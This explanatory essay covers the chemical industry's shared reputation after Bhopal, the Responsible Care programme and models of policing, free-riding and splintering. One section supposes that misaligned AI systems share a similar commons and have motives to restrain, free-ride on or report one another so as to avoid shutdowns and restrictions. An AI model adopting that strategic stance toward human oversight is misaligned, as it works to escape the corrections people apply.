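# Reputation commons and industry self-policing after the Bhopal disaster, and what they suggest about misaligned AIs

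## What happened at Bhopal, and why was it a problem for every chemical company?

A reputation commons is a reputation that several parties share because outsiders judge each of them by what the others do. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett applied the term to industries in 2002. The standard example is the American chemical industry after December 1984, when gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. One company was responsible for the plant, but within three months leading figures elsewhere in the industry were describing the accident as a threat to all of them. By the end of the decade they had set up a joint safety and environment programme, Responsible Care, to win back public trust that no company could regain alone. AI systems may one day face a similar problem if people respond to one system's misconduct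 by restricting many.

### The leak and its aftermath

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the factory of Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American firm Union Carbide. The gas drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods, where most people were asleep.

Estimates of how many people died range from 3,000 to more than 25,000. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), the study that ties Bhopal to the idea of a commons, gives a range of 3,000 to 10,000. The official Indian figure is 5,295. A minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in 2011 that this was the number of cases in which officials had awarded compensation for a death. But an earlier government answer to the Lok Sabha put the number of such awards at 15,190 in May 2003, out of 22,149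 claims. Officials probably moved many of those cases into other categories later. The New Indian Express's *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) reports at least 5,479 deaths, while survivors' organisations claim more than 25,000, according to Pateriya's *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी में हजारों मौत* (2026). Much of the gap comes from deaths in the years after the leak, from illnesses that the gas may or may not have caused.

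A 1985 law gave the Indian government the power to represent all the victims, and in February 1989 the government settled with Union Carbide for $470 million, assuming about 3,000 deaths. The government also took on the duty to cover any shortfall, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*. In 2010 it tried to reopen the settlement and asked for another 78.4 billion rupees ($952 million, according to DW's news report *India*). Five judges of the Supreme Court of India refused in March 2023, in *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation*. Dow, the chemical company that had since bought Union Carbide, emphasizes in its own account, *Government of India Curative Petition*, that the government had itself argued earlier that the original sum was enough.

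Almost everyone with an approved claim has received the small basic payment. By the end of July 2024 the authorities had paid 15.5 billion rupees to 573,959 people, or about 27,000 rupees each, according to the Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster*. Interest and exchange-rate gains on the settlement money later paid for a second instalment of the same size, and 11,286 people had yet to collect it. The government has made extra payments for deaths, cancers and severe injuries, and it still accepts new applications for cancer and kidney failure. Nobody has gone to prison. A court convicted several Indian managers in June 2010 and sentenced them to two years, but they got bail at once. Pateriya reports that their appeals were still before a Bhopal court in December 2026, when three of the accused were alive.

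The site remains polluted. In January 2025 the authorities moved 337 tonnes of stored toxic waste from the derelict factory to an incinerator at Pithampur, in the same state. They finished burning it that June, which left about 900 tonnes of ash. Survivors' groups fear that the ash contains mercury, which could leach into groundwater. The state pollution board's lawyer told the Madhya Pradesh High Court that the ash was within legal limits, but the judges would not rely on his statement alone and demanded a written report, according to ETV Bharat's *Madhya Pradesh HC Directs Pollution Board To Submit Report On Ash* (2026). The board has since filed one, and the case was still open in early December 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*.

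The ash is also the smaller part of the problem. ETV Bharat's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2025) puts the waste still buried in three ponds at the factory at 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Rachna Dhingra, a long-standing campaigner for the survivors, told Chaturvedi (*National Pollution Control Day*, 2026) that about 40 square kilometres of groundwater are contaminated. On the 42nd anniversary, survivors' groups demanded that the authorities drop plans for a memorial on the site and hire experienced international agencies to clean it up.

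Union Carbide knew within five years how much it would have to pay for the leak. The other chemical companies had no settlement to fix what they might lose because of the accident, and there was no obvious limit to those losses.

### Why rivals felt threatened

Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, told the trade press early in 1985, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Ronald Lang, who ran an association of chemical manufacturers, said Bhopal had drawn attention to "the possibility of catastrophe", which the industry had not properly dealt with. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow, later recalled that his company had learned that a firm could have the best record in the world and still be hurt by another firm's accident. Barnett and King, who collect these remarks, also cite an insurance broker's warning, reported in February 1985, that Bhopal had given underwriters,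 already growing more cautious, "an excuse to say no". They were ready to treat any business connected with chemicals as another Bhopal, even one that posed no danger to the public.

Some of this testimony deserves less weight. Anderson ran the company at fault and had good reason to present the problem as the whole industry's. Buzelli was looking back, after Dow had signed up to the joint programme. The insurance remark is better evidence because it dates from the time and concerns a cost that a company could not avoid by being careful. But it is one broker's description of the mood among underwriters, and is far from proof that insurers refused cover to every chemical company. Barnett and King's share-price data, which cover smaller accidents, support the executives' view.

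In opinion polls, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Bhopal does not explain the whole change, since the decade had other well-publicised accidents. The more important finding for the industry was that the public, apart from people who lived within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish between individual chemical companies and the industry as a whole.

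Regulators, journalists and worried parents cannot see from outside how well a given plant has prepared for an accident. Chemical companies make similar things by similar processes, so when one of them has a disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that the rest run similar risks, though this is often unfair to a particular firm. An accident may also reveal that managers skimped on safety systems, which leads outsiders to wonder whether competitors did the same.

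One company's actions can also harm the rest of its industry in ways other than through reputation. Barnett and King note that governments sometimes penalise a whole industry because they cannot tell which companies are at fault, or because one rule for everybody is easier to run. When the American government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for Superfund, its clean-up scheme. Even a company with a spotless reputation would have paid. "Shared penalty" is the broader term for a loss that falls on every member of a group because of what one member did, and the spillover is the part that falls on parties not at fault.

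### How a reputation differs from a fishery

The word "commons" comes from the study of natural resources, where a common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people out of and that each user diminishes for the rest. Anyone with a boat can reach a lobster ground, for example, and every lobster one person traps leaves fewer for everyone else. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people will ruin such a resource if nobody regulates it, because each user keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded with case studies of communities that had managed fisheries, forests and water supplies themselves. They succeeded where users could negotiate rules, see whether others were keeping them, and enforce them. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an essay by King from the Tuck School of Business,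 describes how fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia reduced their own catch limits and ended up with healthier stocks and higher profits.

A public good is equally hard to keep people out of, but one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. A street lamp lights the pavement for every passer-by. The problem is getting people to pay for public goods. Free-riding means benefiting from other people's restraint or effort without contributing, such as when a householder refuses to chip in for the lamp but walks home under it every night.

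Barnett and King use the case of contaminated spinach in the United States to illustrate a reputation commons, in which one firm's failure harms other firms too. News of the contamination hurt sales of all salad products, including those of growers whose produce was clean.

An industry's reputation resembles a fishery in Hardin's argument about the commons, because a careless firm keeps the money it saves and spreads the cost of an accident over its competitors. Unlike a stock of fish, though, a reputation isn't used up when companies benefit from it, and a thousand firms can benefit from public trust as easily as ten. Events damage it, often suddenly, and a single disaster at one plant can do more harm than years of slightly sloppy work at all the others.

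A fish stock also recovers only if people catch fewer fish, whereas a reputation can recover either because companies behave better or because outsiders come to think better of companies that haven't changed. Changing outsiders' opinions doesn't always involve deception. People react more calmly to an accident in a system they understand, such as a train wreck, than to a small mishap in one that seems mysterious, so a company that explains its real risks in advance may face a milder and fairer reaction when something goes wrong. Still, talk is usually cheaper than new equipment, so an industry that wants to restore its reputation will be tempted to rely on talk.

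Whichever method the firms choose, the result is close to a public good. If the public trusts chemical plants again, every chemical company gains, including any that spent nothing and changed nothing.

### How the industry built Responsible Care

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched Responsible Care in 1985. Its code on community relations required plant managers to find out what worried their neighbours, respond to those worries, and tell them about the plant's risks. In the United States, the main trade body was the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which grew out of an 1872 club of sulphuric acid makers and had long defended its members against regulation. The CMA began some outreach work soon after Bhopal. It also improved Chemtrec, a centre it had founded in 1972 to connect emergency crews with experts on the chemicals they were dealing with. It adopted Responsible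 Care as a full programme in October 1989.

As King and Lenox describe it, Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes of management practice, and the codes contained more than 100 practices. One code covered community awareness and emergency response. Three covered running a plant: pollution prevention, process safety, and employee health and safety. The other two, on distribution and product stewardship, covered dealings with suppliers and customers. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) had to adopt the programme, so a company that wanted the CMA's lobbying and contacts had to accept Responsible Care too. The CMA then had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output by volume, but many smaller chemical firms did not join.

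The codes contained more than 100 practices but were not very specific about what members had to do. They set standards for inputs, such as having a programme or employing certain specialists, and let each company choose its own targets. The clearest example is the pollution prevention code, which called for continuing reductions in waste and releases, preferably at the source, but did not say by how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could formally comply either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

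Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to verify it. The CMA's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for this by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because American antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

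The association relied on embarrassment instead. It held meetings where members compared their progress, and a chief executive whose company lagged behind had to sit among his peers. Much of the remaining effort went into opening the industry to the public. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Critics complained in the 1990s that without an outside check nobody could tell which members were safer. A careless company could join for the good name and carry on as before, and its membership would make it harder to spot. Finding out whether that happened requires looking at the members' pollution and accident records.

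The programme eventually got outside checks. In the Tuck School of Business essay, King recounts how he and Lenox studied the programme in 1999 and published unflattering results. He says the industry, after some resistance, changed the programme's leadership, brought in third-party certification (a check by an independent auditor that a member follows the rules) and set up a system for disciplining members that fell short. King is describing the influence of his own research, so his neat account calls for some caution, though he cites a federal government report that also credits the research. The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council (ACC), phased in the certification requirement during the 2000s, more than a decade after the programme's American launch.

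The programme still runs in broadly this form in 2025 and 2026. Responsible Care remains a condition of ACC membership, and independent auditors certify members against one of two management systems, one of which builds on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Chemical associations in dozens of other countries run programmes under the same name. Certification is a real change from a signed self-assessment, but auditors mainly check whether a company has procedures and follows them, not how much it leaks.

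### Companies, and then AI systems

Parties that share a penalty can respond in three basic ways. They can police one another by watching other members and penalizing misconduct; a company that only runs its own plant safely is not policing anybody. They can free-ride, leaving the watching and the spending to others. Or they can splinter, either by distinguishing themselves so clearly from the group that its failures no longer affect them, or by exposing other members to save themselves. Responsible Care had elements of all three from the start. Its meetings were a mild kind of policing, its self-assessments left room for free-riding, and a membership badge could in principle support splintering by helping outsiders tell members from nonmembers.

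The same choice could arise among misaligned AIs, which are AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Suppose that several such systems exist, built separately and with different aims, and that humans catch one of them doing serious harm. The backlash might include shutdowns, restrictions or new laws. It might also fall on systems that had no part in the harm, because outsiders would find it hard to tell them apart, much as underwriters grew wary of harmless chemical businesses in 1985. Each system would then have a stake in what the others do, and a possible motive to restrain them, to leave the restraining to someone else, or to report them. AI companies share a reputation commons too, but their incentives are a separate matter, because a developer and a misaligned system it has trained have different aims.

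## When does a shared penalty lead to policing, free-riding or splintering?

Scholars had debated how groups with a common interest behave for decades before anyone applied the question to chemical companies. Early theorists expected free-riding almost everywhere. Later ones worked out when groups cooperate instead, and why some members prefer to leave.

### Why groups fail, and how some succeed

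Hardin argued that voluntary restraint would not save a commons whose users keep the gains from overuse and share the damage. He had no faith in appeals to conscience, because people who followed them would lose out to people who didn't. He thought users needed either private property or coercion that most of them had agreed to.

The economist Mancur Olson had made a more general case three years earlier, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested members of a group leave the work to others, because they enjoy the result whether or not they help. Many scholars had assumed that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. Olson allowed for exceptions when one member gains so much from the result that it is worth providing alone, which is most likely in a small group, or when an organisation offers private benefits that outsiders can't get. People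 then join for those benefits, and their dues support the common cause. The CMA's lobbying and contacts were benefits of this kind.

Ostrom accepted that people are tempted to free-ride, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she asked why some communities had resisted the temptation for generations. The successful groups made, monitored and enforced their own rules, and they usually had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who had a right to the resource. They punished first offenders lightly, perhaps with a token fine, and kept serious penalties for repeat offenders. The rules often made monitoring easy. Where farmers took turns drawing irrigation water, for example, the next farmer had good reason to check that the current one stopped on time.

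Some groups punished offenders more harshly. New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of people who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean shunned merchants who cheated. Companies have fewer options. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the law forbids a company to wreck a rival's property, and that American antitrust rules stop an industry from organising a boycott of a careless firm or raising its costs. A company can also quit a voluntary programme as soon as the penalties begin to hurt.

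### How a group gets a bad name and keeps it

Companies share a reputation only because of what outsiders can and can't see, whereas fishermen share a stock of fish whatever anyone thinks of them. The economist Jean Tirole developed the first formal model of this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, a 1993 working paper that a journal published in 1996.

Tirole starts from the fact that outsiders observe individuals imperfectly. If outsiders could see exactly how each member had behaved, they would judge each on its own record and ignore the group's name. If they could see nothing about individuals, members would gain nothing by behaving well, so none would bother. Collective reputations arise in between, when outsiders know something about an individual and infer the rest from what they know of the group.

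His main example is corruption. In each period, every agent meets a new customer, who can either trust the agent with an important job or offer a minor one, where cheating does less damage. Some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who gain by cheating now but lose if future customers stop trusting them. Customers cannot see which type an agent is. They may find out that an agent has cheated before, but an agent with a clean record may have cheated without being noticed.

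In the simplest version of the model, as long as customers trust people with clean records, an opportunist stays honest if

G < δ · x · (B − b)

Here G is the gain from cheating once, B − b is how much more an important job is worth to the agent than a minor one, and x is the chance that a customer learns of past cheating. δ is a number below 1 that measures how much the next period matters to the agent, and it falls if the agent is likely to leave before then. So agents behave when exposure is likely, trust is valuable and they expect to stay long enough to benefit from it.

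But customers' trust depends on how opportunists behave. Suppose 30% of agents are always honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. (These numbers are illustrative, not Tirole's.) Each period, newcomers replace a tenth of the agents. A customer has an even chance of finding out about past cheating, and offers the important job only to an agent who is at least 75% likely to be honest. If the opportunists behave, 94% of agents with clean records will do an honest job, so customers trust them and a clean record is worth keeping. If the opportunists cheat, the figure drops to 44%, so customers trust nobody and the opportunists have no reason to keep a clean record. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same mix of agents.

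Tirole then introduces a shock. For one period the rewards for cheating are so large that every opportunist cheats, and then conditions return to normal. Opportunists who cheated keep cheating because their records are already at risk. Customers cannot tell which agents were around during the bad period, so they distrust newcomers as well. With the numbers above, that suspicion would last for six periods even if every newcomer behaved perfectly. Suppose the extra value of an important job over a minor one is three times the gain from cheating, and agents value each future period 5% less than the one before. Those values kept opportunists honest before the shock, but now a newcomer does slightly better by cheating throughout than by waiting for trust to return. So the newcomers cheat, the next arrivals face the same suspicion, and the group's bad reputation persists after the original cheats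 have left. Tirole describes the later agents as suffering for the "original sin" of their elders.

A one-period crackdown may have no lasting effect, because suspicion takes longer than that to fade. But a group can sometimes rebuild its reputation, and Tirole derives the conditions for this in a later version of the paper.

He also looks at groups that can expel members. Car buyers never learn which worker fitted the brakes, so they can't punish that worker individually. The employer can trace a fault and sack the worker, but this threat is a deterrent only if the job is worth keeping. A firm with a poor reputation sells at lower prices and has less to share with its workers, so the threat of dismissal deters them less. A group that loses its good reputation therefore also loses some of its power to discipline its members.

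Tirole wrote about citizens and employees, and management scholars applied his idea to companies in an industry. The fit is imperfect, because in his corruption model nobody polices anybody else and trust erodes through many small betrayals, whereas the chemical industry's problem became acute after one catastrophe. But his account of inherited suspicion does apply to companies, so a chemical company founded in 1990 could still be distrusted because of the 1984 Bhopal disaster.

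### Whether to repair a reputation or leave it

In their 2002 chapter, *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, King, Lenox and Barnett explain that a company outsiders cannot tell apart from its rivals can either work with them to improve their shared reputation or try to stop sharing it. Lenox calls the second option privatising the commons.

It is hard for a company to separate its reputation from its industry's. A clean company can publish detailed figures on its pollution, but they are of little use to outsiders if its competitors publish nothing. Lenox adds that activists may use the figures against the company that released them. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, note that Nike, Gap and Starbucks all suffered in campaigns against their industries despite offering better working conditions than their peers.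 Activists may even prefer to target a responsible company because it is more likely to give in.

Working with rivals is difficult partly because the firms that outsiders are most likely to confuse, those that make similar things in similar ways, are also the fiercest competitors. When some clothing firms in California tried to form an alliance against sweatshops after a scandal in 1995, others suspected a commercial trick and stayed away, according to Yue and Ingram. *Finding a Working Balance Between Competitive and Communal Strategies* (Barnett, 2006) also describes each company as dividing a limited budget between getting ahead of rivals and improving the position it shares with them.

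Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, followed the forestry and salmon-farming industries of British Columbia through two decades of environmental protest. Firms in both industries campaigned together at first, but some later broke away. Earlier writers had mostly attributed such moves to a desire to stand out from competitors, but Winn and colleagues found that some firms broke away to survive.

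Lenox sorts companies by whether they join a joint programme and whether they actually improve. Leaders do both, and in the chemical industry they were mostly large firms such as Dow and DuPont. Laggards join but don't improve. Free riders do neither. Loners improve but don't join, sometimes because they think the other members' reputation would hurt their own. Laggards also free-ride in the ordinary sense, and they can claim membership as well.

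### Ten firms with one reputation

A worked example shows how the same firms can free-ride, police each other or splinter. Suppose an industry has ten identical firms, and an incident at any of them costs every firm 100. A careless firm has a 3% chance of an incident each year, which it can cut to 1% by spending 5 on precautions.

If nobody takes care, each firm faces ten risks of 3%, for an expected loss of 30 a year. If everybody takes care, each firm's expected loss is 10 and its precautions cost 5, so it is better off by 15. But one firm's precautions cut its own expected loss by only 2, less than the 5 they cost, while its rivals get the other 18 of the benefit. So no firm takes care unless something else makes it, as Hardin would predict.

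Policing might change this. Suppose a firm can make one neighbour careful by spending 4 a year on inspections and pressure. Every firm gains 2 when that neighbour becomes careful, so a firm that polices alone loses 2. Five firms that split the cost would each pay 0.8 and have a net gain of 1.2.

Each of the five would do even better, however, if only the other four paid. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing a free-rider is itself a contribution to the common good, and members can shirk it just as they shirk precautions. If one firm drops out, the other four pay 1 each and still come out ahead, so they carry on and the firm that left benefits without paying. The same is true if a second firm leaves. The departures can stop at three firms, because if another left, the remaining two would only break even and would probably give up. A small core of firms may therefore keep a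 programme going while the rest benefit for nothing. Lenox reports similar results from theoretical work and from his own research with King.

Members could also punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried this in computer simulations in 1986. Norms tended to collapse when players punished only the original offence, but held up when players also punished those who let it pass. In an industry, companies would have to penalise a rival for being too lenient with another rival, which is a lot to expect even where the law allows it.

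A firm with more at stake has less need of partners. Suppose one firm is so large that every incident costs it 300. Precautions save it 6 and cost 5, so it takes them. Policing a neighbour also saves it 6 and costs 4, so it is worth policing all nine. Its total yearly cost falls from 90 to 71. Each small firm's cost falls from 30 to 15, and the small firms pay nothing towards the policing. In this example, a firm gains from policing without partners if its exposure is more than twice the normal level, but it gains from taking precautions voluntarily only if its exposure is more than two and a half times normal. A firm between these two levels would gain by forcing precautions on its neighbours while skipping them itself.

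Splintering depends on how much a firm must pay to get outsiders to judge it separately. Suppose this costs 15 a year. While the others are careless, the nine other firms' incidents cost a firm 27 a year, so separating leaves it 12 better off. If outsiders also stop blaming the remaining firms for what the departed one does, the next three firms to leave avoid losses of 24, 21 and 18. A fifth would avoid exactly 15 and gain nothing, so six firms stay. The leavers and the stayers all end up paying 18 a year.

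| Outcome | Expected losses per firm | Spending per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes care | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Everybody takes care and policing is free | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Everybody takes care and shares the cost of policing | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Four firms leave, nobody takes care: the leavers | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Four firms leave, nobody takes care: the other six | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Once every firm is careful, the other nine firms' incidents cost a firm only 9, so paying 15 to avoid them makes no sense. Good policing therefore discourages splintering. But if policing costs each member 4, a firm that leaves avoids that charge and may also be able to drop its precautions. Its total would then be 18, against 19 for staying. Outsiders can prevent this by treating a firm separately only when it shows that it is careful, which would raise the cost of leaving to 21.

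The large firm has the most to gain from leaving as well as from policing. If it too could separate itself for 15, it would pay 23 in total instead of 71, and the industry would lose the firm that polices it. It stays only if separation would cost it more than 63. That may well be realistic, because people usually associate an industry with its biggest names. A company like Dow could hardly have persuaded the public in the 1980s that it had nothing to do with chemicals.

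This assumes that losses add up. In *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, Fauchart and Cowan argue that an industry's reputation is more and more often a "weak link" good, meaning the worst performer sets the level for everyone.

Suppose that one careless firm is enough to cost every firm the full 30, and that the cost falls to 10 only when every firm is careful. The last careless firm then costs each of the others 20 a year, so any of them would gain by paying 4 to bring it into line. A careful firm would gain even if it had to pay to bring four careless firms into line by itself. But when every firm is careless, a firm that takes care alone gains nothing, so no firm wants to go first. If Fauchart and Cowan are right, policing is easier to keep going than the ten-firm example suggests, but harder to start.

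### What tips the balance

In the example, the outcome depends on the size of the largest stake and the cost of separation. The success of policing also depends on whether members can see one another's conduct, whether they can punish it, and how long they expect to stay.

The outcome depends partly on who can see each company's conduct. If outsiders can see it, they can blame the right company and the shared penalty disappears. Policing requires insiders who can see what outsiders can't. Competitors are often well placed for this because they understand the equipment and know the shortcuts. Yue and Ingram make this point about bankers in nineteenth-century New York, who could judge the value of one another's assets far better than depositors could. If even insiders can't tell who is careful, free-riding is likely.

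A voluntary programme can punish a member by no more than the value of membership, because the member can always leave. In the example, a member that secretly skips its precautions saves 5 and adds 2 to its own expected losses, so it gains 3 a year. The threat of expulsion deters it only if the yearly chance of getting caught, multiplied by the value of membership, exceeds 3. If auditors catch one shirker in four each year, membership has to be worth more than 12. The threat deters nobody if the association never expels anyone, however valuable membership is.

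Without that threat, two problems familiar from insurance appear. One is moral hazard, in which people take more risks once they are protected. Members sign the code, enjoy its protection and then neglect the work. Lenox thinks that this can lower the standard itself. A company in court can defend itself by showing that it followed normal industry practice, and that practice weakens if every member does a little less each year.

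Adverse selection concerns who joins. A company with a dangerous plant has more lawsuits and inspections to fear, so it gains more than a safe company does from belonging to a respected programme. If joining is easy and nobody checks, the risky firms will be the keenest to join. Yue and Ingram compare this to George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a middling price and owners of good cars stop selling. Once outsiders suspect that membership says little about safety, the best companies have less reason to join. Lenox saw signs of both problems in Responsible Care's first decade. He and Jennifer Nash also compared four trade-association programmes and found that those with a history of expelling members had avoided attracting the dirtier firms. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox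 presents it as speculation.

Expelling laggards does nothing about the companies that never joined. To deal with them, Lenox suggests making the programme a reliable enough signal that outsiders reward only its members. The members then splinter from the rest of the industry as a group and share the cost, but they have to police one another strictly, since one bad member would spoil the signal. Leading firms can also lobby the government to impose their standard on everybody. That ends the free-riding, but it is no longer self-regulation, and smaller competitors may suspect that the aim is to drive them out.

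How long members expect to stay matters because the benefits of restraint arrive later than the savings from neglect. Suppose the ten firms agree to take care, and to abandon the agreement for good if they discover that anyone has cheated. A cheat gains 3 this year and, if caught, loses 15 in every later year it remains in the industry. If its chance of surviving from each year to the next is p, the expected future loss is 15 × p/(1 − p). When cheating is always discovered, the threat deters any firm with a better than one-in-six chance of surviving each year. If that chance is 50%, the others need to catch at least one cheat in five, and if it is 90%, one in 45 is enough. A company close to bankruptcy, or about to sell its chemical business, has little to lose from being caught.

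That calculation makes cooperation look easier than it is. To carry out the threat, nine firms must each accept an extra cost of 15 a year to punish one, so a cheat may reasonably expect to be forgiven. Ostrom's communities avoided this problem by using small penalties that fell only on the offender, which the others could impose with little loss to themselves.

### Can shame do the work of sanctions?

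Because the law rules out most of the penalties that fishermen use, much depends on whether companies respond to disapproval, and theorists disagree about whether they do. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in 1989 that shaming can be a powerful deterrent. In the 1990s, Joseph Rees, who studied the nuclear and chemical industries, and other scholars of self-regulation applied similar ideas to companies. They argued that managers who meet regularly come to feel accountable to one another and may in time adopt the programme's aims as their own. If that happens, a chief executive in the example who would be ashamed to skip precautions no longer saves 3 by doing so.

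Lenox doubts that informal pressure is enough. He and King found little sign that it had kept bad performers out of Responsible Care in the early 1990s, and he concludes that such programmes are only as effective as their explicit sanctions. Trade associations depend on voluntary members and mostly exist to lobby for them, so they are poorly suited to disciplining their members.

Yue and Ingram take a position in between, arguing that informal pressure works in a close-knit community whose members meet often and would lose friends and business by cheating. Manhattan's bankers belonged to such a community, but they also faced inspections and the threat of expulsion. The chemical industry consists largely of multinationals with plants all over the world, whose executives can hardly monitor one another, and shame has no effect on a company that feels no loyalty to the group.

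Laboratory evidence gives some support to both camps. In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) had volunteers alternate between paying into a common pool and deciding whether to give money to one another. Contributions to the pool stayed high while players expected further rounds of giving, and fell quickly towards zero when they no longer did. Reputation sustained cooperation without formal punishment, but it worked because players could withhold money from people with a bad reputation, which is a kind of sanction. Companies that trade with one another could similarly refuse to deal with a firm that has a bad reputation, although an organised refusal would raise antitrust problems.

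Shaming largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because a disapproving look at a meeting takes little effort and members have less reason to leave it to somebody else. But punishments that are easy to impose are usually mild. In the ten-firm example, embarrassment would change a firm's behaviour only if it were as bad for the firm as losing more than 3 a year, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

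Public exposure would hurt a careless company far more than embarrassment at a private meeting. But while outsiders still judge the industry as a whole, news of one company's failings damages every company in it, including the one that exposed the failings. Members therefore have a reason to keep their criticism private, and outsiders, who see no punishment, have a reason to assume there is none. Exposing others most benefits a company that is confident outsiders will see it as different, and such a company may no longer need the group.

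## Did accidents at one chemical company hurt the others, and did Responsible Care change that?

Americans' opinion of the chemical industry sank during the 1980s. In polls that King and Lenox report, people thought the industry had no self-control, did not listen to the public and did not put safety first. The figures for the decline come from a document that the CMA published in 1993, when it was promoting Responsible Care, so they call for some caution. King and Lenox cite Dave Buzelli of Dow for the finding that few people told one company from another.

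Polls can't show whether one company's accident costs its rivals money, because an unpopular company can still prosper, especially if its customers are other manufacturers who know its products well. Researchers have mostly studied share prices instead. If investors expect an accident to bring stricter rules, more expensive insurance or lost sales to a whole industry, shares in companies that weren't involved should fall too.

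### Reading harm from share prices

The usual method is an event study, which compares how a share price moved just after an event with how it would normally have moved. Researchers first look at how the share followed the stock market over the previous year or so. On any given day,

expected return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's usual drift, and b, known as beta, measures how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a is zero, b is 0.9 and the market falls 1% on the day after an accident. The expected return is then −0.9%. If the share falls 2%, its abnormal return is −1.1%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Shares move for many reasons, so one company's figure means little. Researchers therefore average over many companies or events.

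Rivals can also gain from an accident, because customers may move to them while the damaged plant is shut. In *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*, Brown, Corbet and colleagues call this the switch effect and call the damage from shared suspicion the contagion effect. They take both terms from a study of air crashes. A rival's share price shows only the net result of the two effects. If it doesn't move, the rival may have suffered no contagion, or new customers may have made up for it.

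Studies of product recalls have found both losses and gains for rival companies. Jarrell and Peltzman found in 1985 that when one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rival companies' shares fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company recalling them. But *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 American recalls between 1990 and 2014, reports that rivals' shares rose briefly. A review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) cites a 2021 study that found a loss for rivals.

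Sales figures avoid some of the difficulty with share prices. In 2007 American regulators issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that sales fell sharply at toy makers that had recalled nothing. Companies that had recalled toys sold fewer of the types involved, but their sales of dissimilar toys showed no sign of damage. So parents seem to have worried more about the type of toy than about its maker.

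After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Hill and Schneeweis found that the combined value of electric utilities' shares fell. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, also describe a dramatic effect on returns throughout the industry. Investors had practical reasons to worry, because utilities cancelled several planned reactors afterwards and safety rules became tighter, as Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) note in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*.

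Investors distinguished among the utilities. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* reports heavier losses for utilities that relied more on nuclear power, were already in trouble with the regulator or had reactors near cities. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* finds little change in the utilities' betas and concludes that such an accident is mainly one company's problem and matters little to investors who own a wide range of shares. Utility shares could still have had a one-off fall, since beta measures only how strongly a share tends to move with the market.

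The oil industry shows the risk of relying on what executives say about the effects of another company's accident. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989, a manager at Amoco complained that his company had "to live with the sins of our brothers". Yet Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, found that the shares of 25 other oil companies rose over the next fifteen trading days. The spill interrupted supplies from Alaska, so investors were probably expecting higher oil prices. There was still some harmful spillover, because the gains were smaller for larger companies and for those that discussed Alaskan operations in their financial reports.

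### Chemical shares after Bhopal

Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, divided American chemical companies into two groups. The first used isocyanates, the family of chemicals that escaped at Bhopal, or the related cyanates, and the second used neither. Over the first five trading days after the disaster, Union Carbide lost about 26% of its value. The first group lost 1.9% and the second 1.2%, and both losses were only weakly statistically significant.

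Both groups' shares reached their lowest point about ten trading days after the news and had fully recovered by the twentieth, when Union Carbide was still down by about a quarter. Kalra and colleagues think that investors sold partly because they didn't know how bad the news was, and bought the shares back as the facts became clearer. On this evidence, Bhopal lowered other chemical companies' share prices by about 1% to 2% for a few weeks.

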